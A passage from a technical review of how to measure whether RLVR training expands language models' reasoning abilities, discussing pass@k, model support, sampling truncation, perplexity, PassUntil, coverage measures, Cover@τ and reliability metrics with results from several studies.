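
| Group | Base model's success probability, p | Successes in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 0.6 | 154 or more |
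| Reachable | 0.1 to 0.6 | 26 to 153 |
| Boundary | About 0.002 to 0.1 | 1 to 25 |
| Out of reach | About 0.002 or less | 0 |

A pass@256 of 40% separates the last two groups. Zhou predicts that coverage losses will concentrate in the boundary group. On these problems, the small sets of outputs used in training often contain no success to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep making the model's outputs less varied.

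Chance alone would also put losses there, because an unchanged model hardly ever fails an easy problem 256 times in a row. To keep luck from inflating the result, Zhou assigns problems to groups using one set of base-model samples and measures the base model's pass@256 with another. If the same samples were used for both, problems with p = 1/256 would enter the boundary group only after the base model had solved them, so its score on them would always be 100%. A second run of the same model would solve only 63% of them, which would look like a 37-point drop.

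Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and tested it on 3,000 problems sorted in this way. Pass@256 in the boundary group fell by an average of 39 points, with 654 problems lost. For problems that the base model failed to solve in eight attempts, Zhou then replaced the usual reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. With this change, the average number of lost boundary problems fell to 91.

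The design is sound, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The appendix gives an average of 201 lost problems across all four groups, which cannot be right if the boundary group alone lost 654. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks. Zhou describes the runs as new, with twice the batch size and more than six times as many training steps, so identical results would be very unlikely. Until someone repeats the experiment, the success counts and the Countdown resampling are better evidence that a model can lose problems it could solve before RLVR.

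## Likelihood and support

The fifth premise is that a success at a feasible budget shows a skill, not just a nonzero probability of success. Researchers often discuss this premise in terms of a model's support, the set of outputs to which the model gives any probability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, for instance, presents pass@k as a test of whether a correct path exists "anywhere within the model's output distribution". In this literal sense, a correct path almost always exists, so no test is needed to establish it.

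### Why almost everything is in the support

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(z_i) / (the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j).

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest one has a probability of at most about 2 × 10^−9. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities; *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives this formula just before defining pass@k. This product is also positive, so the model's nominal support contains every finite text that the generation rules permit.

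The nominal support therefore includes correct solutions to every problem that has one within the model's length limit, along with all the wrong solutions that fit. This is true of any current model and also of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Wu and colleagues still think it unlikely that RLVR could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's distribution already contains the trained model's reasoning paths. This claim is informative only if it means that the base model produces those paths often enough to matter. Pass@8, the largest k in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, is likewise informative only about how often the model succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, the success probability p could still be as high as 0.31 at 95% confidence, so the test can miss paths that are far from rare.

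### Accessibility at a threshold

Wu and colleagues make the idea precise with a threshold, ε. A problem is accessible to a model at ε if p > ε, where p is the total probability of all accepted outputs under the stated protocol. At ε = 0.001, a problem that the model solves on average once in 500 attempts is accessible, and one that it solves once in 5,000 is not.

With a threshold, training can make a problem accessible without changing the support. Wu and colleagues show this for an idealised form of RLVR, which raises p to a chosen level while staying as close as possible to the base model. The update multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor,

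e^β / (1 − p + e^β × p),

where β sets the strength of the update. If p = 0.00001 and e^β = 1,000, p rises to 0.0099. The problem is now accessible at ε = 0.001, although no output has entered or left the support, and the accepted outputs are still in the same proportions to one another. One person could describe this as bringing out an existing solution and another as making an unsolvable problem solvable, and they would agree on every number.

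The idealised update never lowers p, so it cannot lower pass@k for any k. Reweighting towards correct answers therefore cannot by itself explain why trained models fail to solve problems that their base models solved. These failures must come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as how updates for one problem affect the others.

### How truncation removes outputs

Truncation removes outputs from the support because it gives every excluded token a probability of zero. Suppose top-p is 0.95 and, at some point in a solution, the model gives a probability of 97% to a routine next token and 3% to the token that begins the right idea. Top-p sampling keeps only the routine token, so any solution that has the other token at that point has a probability of zero, and no number of samples will produce it.

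A low temperature makes such cuts more common. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 reduces the less likely one to 2.5%. If top-p of 0.95 is applied afterwards, as is usual, it removes that option. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled with these settings, so their tests could exclude a step that the unmodified model takes one time in ten.

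These cuts compound over a long output. If truncation removes an average of 1% of the probability at each step, only about one in 23,000 of the 1,000-token texts that the untruncated model writes would still be possible. Most of the excluded texts probably have close equivalents that remain possible, and truncation removes many careless errors, so p can easily go up. But a failure under truncation does not show that the model would fail without it. The training runs of Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which made unlikely steps more probable than they were in the test.

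### What makes a budget the right threshold

Yue and colleagues defend the fifth premise by pointing out that their base models succeed with a feasible number of samples, while random typing would almost never find a solution. This shows that p is not astronomically small, but random typing is a very weak comparison. They estimate the chance of typing one particular 200-token solution, whereas the base model gets credit for any text with the right answer. If the verifier checks only a five-token final answer, random typing from the same 30,000-token vocabulary would produce it about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. Any model that can write a plausible number in the right format does vastly better. Even Pythia-160M beat random typing by a huge margin on MATH, and it still did worse than a list of common answers.

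A threshold needs a reason, and training provides one. In their own GRPO run, Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight outputs per problem, for 450 steps on a set of 2,000 problems. That comes to about 230 outputs for each problem over the whole run. If the model had not changed along the way, training would have had the following chances of ever seeing a success to reward:

| Success probability, p | Chance of at least one success in 230 outputs |
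|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 21% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |

A sensible threshold for this run is therefore between 0.001 and 0.01. It would be lower for a longer run or one that drew more outputs per problem. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of outputs per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@128 improved, though the base model still overtook it. They had enough compute for only 220 steps at this setting, so part of the improvement may come from shorter training.

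A problem that starts below the threshold can also rise above it, because training on easier problems can raise p on harder ones until successes start to appear. A threshold chosen this way describes which problems a model is likely to solve during a particular training run, so it is a poor definition of skill.

### The perplexity test

Instead of counting successes, researchers can ask how likely the base model finds a solution that another model wrote. Perplexity is the usual measure. For a text of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, written in response to a problem x,

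perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum over t of log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 1.24 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 81%.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and generated 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RLVR version. They also collected eight responses from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. They then measured each response's perplexity under the base model, which is lower for more predictable text. The RLVR model's responses had perplexities close to the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and the team concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate them.

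The result is good evidence that RLVR did not teach this model a style of writing foreign to the base model. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR did not teach it new solutions, because the sample covers two problems and the team describes no step that separated correct responses from incorrect ones. A wrong answer in familiar language would also have a low perplexity.

### Why likelihood does not give the success probability

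A long text can have a low perplexity and still be very unlikely to be sampled. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.24 has a probability of 1.24^(−1,000), or about 10^−93, so in practice nobody will sample that exact text again. The same is true of nearly every long text the model writes, including its solutions to problems it always solves.

Pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct texts. If a problem had 10^91 correct solutions, each with a probability of 10^−93, the model would solve it once in 100 attempts. If it had 10^83 such solutions, the model would solve it once in ten billion attempts, even though the perplexity of a single solution would be the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, give this as a reason why token probabilities cannot replace sampling. They also point out that even one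 written solution corresponds to several token sequences. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can encode the string "123" as one, two or three tokens.

A text can even have a lower perplexity than everything a model normally produces and still never appear. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a perplexity of 1.67, whereas typical sequences have a perplexity of about 1.96. But all heads has a probability of about 10^−222, so in practice every sequence contains both heads and tails. Likewise, a response with a perplexity in the low part of the base model's range may be unusually predictable rather than typical.

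Averaging over tokens can also hide a decisive step. Suppose a solution has 999 routine tokens with a perplexity of 1.20 and one token, the start of the key idea, with a probability of one in a million. The perplexity of the whole solution is 1.22, almost the same as for the routine tokens alone. But if every correct solution needs that step, the model will solve the problem less than once in a million attempts.

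A score for each step would be more likely to expose such a jump. *RealMath-Eval* used one to study solutions by real students, taking the highest probability that Qwen3-8B gave to any token in the next step. A low score means the model gave every token in the step a low probability. This score can identify steps that are surprising throughout, but it can miss a single surprising choice. In "let x = 17", the equals sign may be easy to predict even if nothing earlier suggested 17. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch this, but it would also flag harmless changes of wording.

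### Solutions written by stronger models

Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ProRL and the model it started from on solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They grouped the problems by which of ProRL and its starting model had solved them. Each cell below gives the perplexity before and after RLVR.

| Problems | Solutions by | AIME24 | AIME25 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
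| Lost (only the starting model solved them) | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.70 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
| Lost | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.54 → 1.98 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| Gained (only ProRL solved them) | DeepSeek-R1 | none | none | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| Gained | Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| Unsolved by both | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.75 → 2.15 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
| Unsolved by both | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 6.05 → 9.76 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

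Perplexity rose on problems the model could no longer solve after training and fell on those it could newly solve, so perplexity gives some information about success. On Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1's solutions were also most predictable under the starting model for problems that model could solve. But the newly solved group is probably very small, since the first version of ProRL newly solved only three Olympiad problems.

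The table shows no perplexity threshold below which problems become solvable. The starting model's perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was 1.39 for AIME25 problems it solved and 1.41 for Olympiad problems it failed. Perplexity can depend more on which model wrote the solution than on the problem. On the unsolved AIME24 problems, the starting model's perplexity was 1.82 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 8.76 for Claude's. This is probably because the starting model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it assigned higher probability to text in that style.

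The changes in perplexity are also far too large to reflect changes in p. For a 1,000-token solution, an increase in perplexity from 1.24 to 1.39 makes that exact text about 10^50 times less likely. The chance of solving the problem cannot have fallen that much. The starting model solved it within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL's chance of solving it is unlikely to be anywhere near 10^−50. Most of the change must be in how the model words its solutions.

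Likelihood can also be used to test whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) did this by having a model choose the candidate answer with the highest log-probability. This method averaged 55.1 on eight reasoning test sets, compared with 73.1 for a detector trained to read the model's internal states. On three sets of factual statements, likelihood scored 5 to 14 points higher than the detector. For reasoning, then, a model's internal states can contain information about which answer is valid that its output probabilities do not show. A low likelihood is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The result does not show that the model could have solved the problems, because recognising a valid answer is easier than producing one.

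### PassUntil

When p is small, a fixed number of samples often produces no success at all. Hu and colleagues proposed PassUntil, which keeps sampling until r outputs have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimate is

PassUntil = r/K.

The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 samples if a problem remained unsolved. The method needs a verifier and a task where guessing almost never works. They therefore excluded multiple-choice questions and, in a task about guessing films from emoji, removed titles that are common words, such as "It".

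The researchers wanted to predict how well a large model would perform before training it. They trained a series of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, measured success rates as low as about one in 100,000, and extrapolated to a model with 2.4 billion. Their formula for the success rate is exp(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted to the smaller models. On HumanEval, they predicted 5.987% and the larger model scored 5.990%. That precision was partly luck, since the error was about 3% of the true value for a second series of models on the same benchmark and 19% on the emoji task.

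For problems that the small models never solved, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference answer, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. They used easier problems to learn how loss relates to success rate, then applied that relationship to the hard ones. They stress that loss alone is not enough, since problems with the same loss can have different success rates. This is a reasonable use of likelihood because the relationship is based on sampling results.

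PassUntil samples until it has r successes and estimates the success probability p from the number of attempts, K. With r = 1, an early lucky success gives a very high estimate, which biases the average upward and matters for claims about latent skill. If p is 0.001, the average estimate is 0.0069, almost seven times the true value. With r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. Both versions need many samples when p is small, since finding one success at p = 0.00001 takes an average of 100,000 attempts.

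### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use likelihood in a way that takes account of the sampling budget. They compare a model with a target distribution, such as the text that it learned from. Let D(y) be the probability of an output y under the target, and M(y) its probability under the model. Then

Cov_N = the probability that D(y)/M(y) ≥ N, when y is drawn from the target.

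Despite the name, a low coverage value is good, because it means that few of the target's outputs are N or more times less likely under the model than under the target. A 1,000-token solution with a probability of 10^−91 under the target and 10^−93 under the model has a ratio of 100, so it counts as missed at N = 64 but not at N = 128. Both probabilities shrink as a text gets longer, but their ratio can stay moderate even when the raw probabilities are too small to be informative.

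The team proves that if Cov_N is small, drawing on the order of N outputs and keeping the best one nearly matches the target's success rate. They also relate the measure to KL divergence, the average of log(D(y)/M(y)) over the target's outputs:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

With a KL divergence of 2 and N = 1,024, the model misses at most 34% of the target's outputs. With a divergence of 20, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information. KL divergence usually grows with the length of the text, so the bound is often useless for long solutions, even when the model covers them well.

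In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. At large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. KL divergence at the end of training also rose in proportion to solution length, whereas the coverage profile did not depend on length.

Nobody knows D(y) for ordinary training text, so Chen, Huang and colleagues choose among saved versions of a model by comparing them with one another. For each pair, they count the reference texts to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability as the one being judged. They pick the version whose highest count is lowest. On the graph task, this selected better models for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence.

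For the RLVR debate, D could be the trained model and M its base model, since researchers can compute both probabilities. Cov_N would then be the share of the trained model's outputs that are at least N times less likely under the base model. This is closer to Yue and colleagues' claim than a perplexity comparison is, but the result would probably depend mostly on small differences in wording. If a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 under the trained model and 1.24 under the base model, it is about 10^14 times less likely under the base model. The solution would count as missed at any feasible budget, even if the base model often solved the problem in slightly different words.

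Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too strict in this way. They suggest a version that compares the probabilities of final answers and ignores how the model reached them. This removes the effect of wording, but it again counts correct answers reached by guessing or flawed reasoning.

### Estimating rare outputs

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied it to a different problem, the chance that a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The model always takes its most likely token, so all the randomness is in the input. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution p(x), they draw them from another distribution, q(x), that makes the rare token more common, and correct for the change:

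probability of the rare token = the average over x drawn from q of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model outputs the token, otherwise 0).

Importance sampling requires the exact probability of each input under the original distribution and a good choice of the sampling distribution q. In one study, researchers used the model's gradients to find inputs that favoured the target token. They tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which they had measured with about 4 billion random inputs. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. Importance sampling gave the best results overall, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

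Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens importance sampling often discovers no suitable input and returns zero. They split the rare event into a series of more common ones. If s measures how close the model is to choosing the target token, and L_1 to L_K are increasingly demanding levels of s, then

probability of reaching L_K = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

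The method estimates a small probability by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, each of which is easy to estimate. For example, six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million. At each step, the method discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It works on the model's activations, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them. It had less bias than the strongest earlier activation method. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was also more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

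Both ideas could in principle be adapted to estimate a base model's p on a problem that only its RLVR version solves. For importance sampling, the trained model is a natural choice of q because it produces many correct solutions. The estimate would weight each accepted solution by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model. Suppose p is 0.0001 for the base model and 0.5 for the trained model. If the two models differed only in how often they chose the right method, every accepted solution would have a weight of 0.0002, and a few dozen samples would be enough to estimate the base model's p.

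In practice, the two models also differ slightly on most other tokens. If these differences add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token to the log of the weight, the weights over 1,000 tokens vary so much that importance sampling needs about four times as many samples as running the base model. Splitting avoids these weights by estimating the chance of reaching each stage of a solution from the previous one. But it needs a reliable score for unfinished solutions, and it can miss correct solutions that score badly until near the end.

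## What pass@k leaves out: reliability and variety of solutions

A success rate of one in 1,000 may be high enough for training to reinforce, but people normally expect a far higher rate from someone who has a skill. Researchers set different thresholds for capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a problem as within a model's capability if its success probability p is above a threshold of 0.001 to 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats any p below about 0.023, the upper bound after 128 failures, as practically zero, and sets a separate threshold for reliable capability. Pass@k has only an implicit threshold, which falls as k rises.

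### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues make the threshold explicit with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the success probability p is at least τ. If a model's success probabilities on four problems are 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.001, its Cover@0.001 is 100%, its Cover@0.2 is 50% and its Cover@0.8 is 25%. Researchers use the observed rate c/n in place of p, so a problem close to the threshold can be misclassified by chance. With 32 outputs, a problem with p = 0.15 has an observed rate of at least 0.2 about 19% of the time.

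Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The proof has three steps:

1. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is zero at p = 0, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). Integrating the slope from 0 to p therefore gives back 1 − (1 − p)^k.
2. The integral can run from 0 to 1 instead, if the slope is multiplied by 1 where τ ≤ p and by 0 elsewhere.
3. Averaging over problems turns these ones and zeros into the share of problems with p of at least τ, which is Cover@τ.

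The result is

pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) are the density of the beta distribution Beta(1, k), which has a mean of 1/(k + 1).

| k | Average threshold | 95% of the weight lies below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.023 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.0029 |

Pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve because it weights every threshold equally. At k = 1,024, almost all the weight is on thresholds near 0.001.

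Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 8, A scores 99.6% and B still scores 50%, so A looks far more capable. Cover@τ also shows where A is weaker. A scores 100% at every threshold up to 0.5 and 0% at every threshold above that, while B scores 50% throughout. The area between the two curves is 0.25 where A leads and 0.25 where B leads.

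They also prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So if two models' pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. The reverse does not hold, since the Cover@τ curves of A and B cross even though A's pass@k is never lower than B's.

Dragoi and colleagues conclude that Cover@τ contains more information than pass@k. This is true of pass@k at a single k, but the complete curve, for every k, determines the whole distribution of p and therefore Cover@τ. For instance, B's curve can be flat only if every p is 0 or 1. The advantage of Cover@τ is that it makes reliability easy to see.

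### Results on OMEGA

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RLVR methods on five kinds of OMEGA problem, then tested the trained models on problems that differed systematically from the training problems. The table gives average scores for the starting model and three of the methods. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new models' probabilities for whole outputs instead of single tokens. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy.

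| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The starting model loses 93% of its coverage between the two thresholds, while the model trained with KL-Cov, the best method, loses 30%. The trained models solve more problems at both thresholds and are much more reliable on the ones they solve.

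The starting model was less erratic on an integration task from Reasoning Gym, where its coverage fell only from 55.7% to 39.7% between the two thresholds. One of the five methods, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct solutions, ended with lower coverage than the starting model at both thresholds.

Both thresholds are also far above the success rates that produce a crossover. On OMEGA's harder probability problems, where the starting model led at large k, it was strong at thresholds below 0.01 but dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025. The crossover and the trained models' greater reliability can both be real because they concern different ranges of p.

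A threshold excludes uniform guessing only if it exceeds the guesser's success rate, which is 0.033 when choosing among the 30 answers in the easier probability set. The threshold does not exclude faulty reasoning that regularly gives the right answer. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ checks only the final answer, and note that researchers could combine it with a check of the reasoning.

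### Requiring several successes

Other measures require several successes in a fixed number of attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a problem the model solves with probability p on each attempt, this is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

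Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, generalise both pass@k and pass^k. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. If that share comes to m attempts after rounding up, the estimate for one problem is

the sum over j from m to k of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k).

Setting m = 1 gives pass@k, and setting m = k gives pass^k. Each version is again a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights from the Beta(m, k − m + 1) distribution and an average threshold of m/(k + 1). The table shows four versions for models A and B with k = 16.

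| Successes required | Average threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 (pass@16) | 0.06 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 of 16 | 0.47 | 59.8% | 50% |
| 12 of 16 | 0.71 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 16 of 16 (pass^16) | 0.94 | under 0.1% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues found that models of the time scored much lower when they had to get a problem right on every attempt. On LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 81.1% with greedy decoding, but 69.5% when all 16 attempts had to be right. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 72.7% to 40.1%.

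Newer models show an even wider gap on office work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 accounting tasks. The highest pass@8 was 21.5%, from Muse-Spark-1.1, and the highest pass^8 was 2.6%, from GPT-5.6-Sol. The model that solved the most tasks at least once was therefore not the most consistent.

Grading errors probably account for part of that gap. Pass^k is vulnerable to false rejects, as pass@k is to false accepts, because one wrong rejection fails the whole series. The language model that graded the accounting tasks wrongly rejected 2.6% of the criteria that human experts considered met. If those errors were independent, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would pass about 77% of the time, and eight flawless answers in a row would all pass only 13% of the time. The real pass rate for the series is probably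 higher, since a grader tends to repeat its errors.

When majority voting requires more than half of the outputs to be right, its score approaches Cover@0.5 as the number of outputs grows. Dragoi and colleagues point out that the usual rule, which takes the most common answer, has no fixed threshold. A right answer with probability 0.2 wins if the wrong answers are scattered, while one with probability 0.45 loses if a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.55.

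### How reliable a skill has to be

The philosophical case for a threshold starts from the difference between being able to do something and doing it by accident. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text a language model could produce, but they argue that it is able to do very little.

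On their account, a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, under some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, the model must reliably succeed whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. The word "tried" is shorthand and does not commit them to the view that models have intentions.

One proposed test of whether an output is directed at a task is to vary the prompt and check whether the answer changes only when it should. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model that answers 57 because the prompt told it to output 57 whatever the question would fail, because it would still answer 57 after the change to 24. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures reliability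 on the rest.

By Harding and Sharadin's criterion, a base model can have a capability even when its success rate is too low to count under Cover@τ. Suppose that, in 1,000 outputs, a base model drifts into unrelated text 900 times and answers correctly in 80 of the other 100. Its p is only 0.08, but it solves the problem in 80% of the outputs that attempt it. If it did as well on similar problems, Harding and Sharadin could credit it with the capability. They could not credit a model that attempts the problem in all 1,000 outputs and solves it once, unless another prompt or sampling method made it succeed much more often.

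Harding and Sharadin set no numerical threshold. They say the threshold depends on the capability, and that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, even a single case may be a concern.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy tasks, shows how much a strict rule can change a score. It contains 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt, for example, asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, and the paper uses these results to estimate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times.

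The five best models were right in 96–98% of single attempts. When all 16 attempts had to be correct, their average fell to 85.8%, although their estimated chance of at least one success in 16 was 100%. Kelly and colleagues argue that pass@1 and pass@k hide this shortfall, which matters to anyone who needs a task done correctly every time.

The strict score reflects consistent failure as well as unreliability. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest from prompts with mixed results. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example of ten tasks, each attempted four times. At first, a model solves nine tasks every time and one never, so it scores 90% whether a task requires one success or four. If it later solves six every time and four never, both scores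 fall to 60%. If it instead solves each of the original nine in only some attempts, the score requiring one success stays at 90% and the score requiring four falls to zero.

Human results on *Humanity's First Exam* are a reason not to require perfect consistency for having a skill. Four people each answered the original prompt of every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 prompts (63%), even though the researchers had kept only prompts that at least three of the four answered correctly. A reviewer attributed every error to the person rather than a flaw in the prompt, but such errors don't mean that people lack skills such as counting mugs.

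Reliability, like pass@k, depends on the protocol. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score under the all-16 rule from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of at least one success stayed close to 100%.

A softer threshold does not require perfection, but its exact value is arbitrary. On OMEGA, GRPO beats GSPO at τ = 0.2 and loses to it at τ = 0.8. A user can set the threshold by deciding how many failures are tolerable, but someone asking what a model can do has no such basis for choosing one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the choice by measuring capability as average success.

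Thresholds also make it harder for problems with long solutions to count as solved. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the proof about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, it completes the proof 36% of the time. At τ = 0.2 the theorem now counts as solved when it didn't before, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

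A model that rarely succeeds may still succeed through skill. Cover@τ sets a reliability threshold, which shows whether a user could depend on the model. But like pass@k, it cannot distinguish a model that finds a sound proof once in 1,000 attempts from one that guesses among 1,000 possible answers. The proof is much stronger evidence of skill, because a program without the skill would hardly ever produce a long valid proof.

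### Different solutions with the same pass@k

Pass@k also leaves out how varied a model's correct solutions are. Two models might both solve a problem with p = 0.5, one always in the same way and the other in ten different ways, each with a probability of 5%. Their pass@k is identical at every k, but in eight attempts the first model produces at most one distinct correct solution, while the second produces 3.4 on average.

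Variety can still affect pass@k indirectly. If a model's usual method fails on a problem, having a second method raises p for that problem. Partly for this reason, researchers often use pass@k at large k to check whether training has made a model's solutions less varied.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tested whether it works as such a check. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems with two main methods, GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). RFT samples eight outputs per problem, keeps the shortest one that the verifier accepts, and trains the model to imitate it. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds and tested the models on 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 outputs per problem.

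| Measure | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy per token | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

All three measures of variety rose in every RFT run and fell in every GRPO run. The two methods differed clearly in pass@1 but not in pass@8 or pass@32. At those sampling budgets, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 2 to 3 percentage points, so it might have missed a smaller one.

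Much of the difference in variety comes from accuracy. A GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore compared correct outputs with one another. They used only two seeds because a logging error had destroyed the data for the third. The share of three-word sequences that were unique was 15% lower for GRPO than for RFT, and 14% lower after they cut all outputs to the same length. This is better evidence of a loss of variety, but it measures wording, and two outputs that use the same method can share few phrases.

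A high pass@32 leaves little room for models to differ, so the team repeated the test on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO scored higher than RFT at k = 1 and k = 2, and the difference was not detectable from k = 4 onward. But the starting model had a higher average score than both at every k. RFT was about 3 points below it at k = 1, 2 and 4, while GRPO's shortfall was within the margin of error.

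The experiment shows that scores at k = 8 and k = 32 can be similar even when two methods change a model's outputs in opposite ways. Because it used one small model and the methods differ in several ways at once, it cannot identify what caused the changes in variety.

### Counting distinct solutions

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, propose a measure that counts different solutions directly. UCC@k, short for Unique Correct Count, is the expected number of distinct correct solutions among k outputs. They group a problem's correct outputs into clusters of similar text and calculate

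UCC@k = the sum over clusters j of 1 − C(n − s_j, k)/C(n, k),

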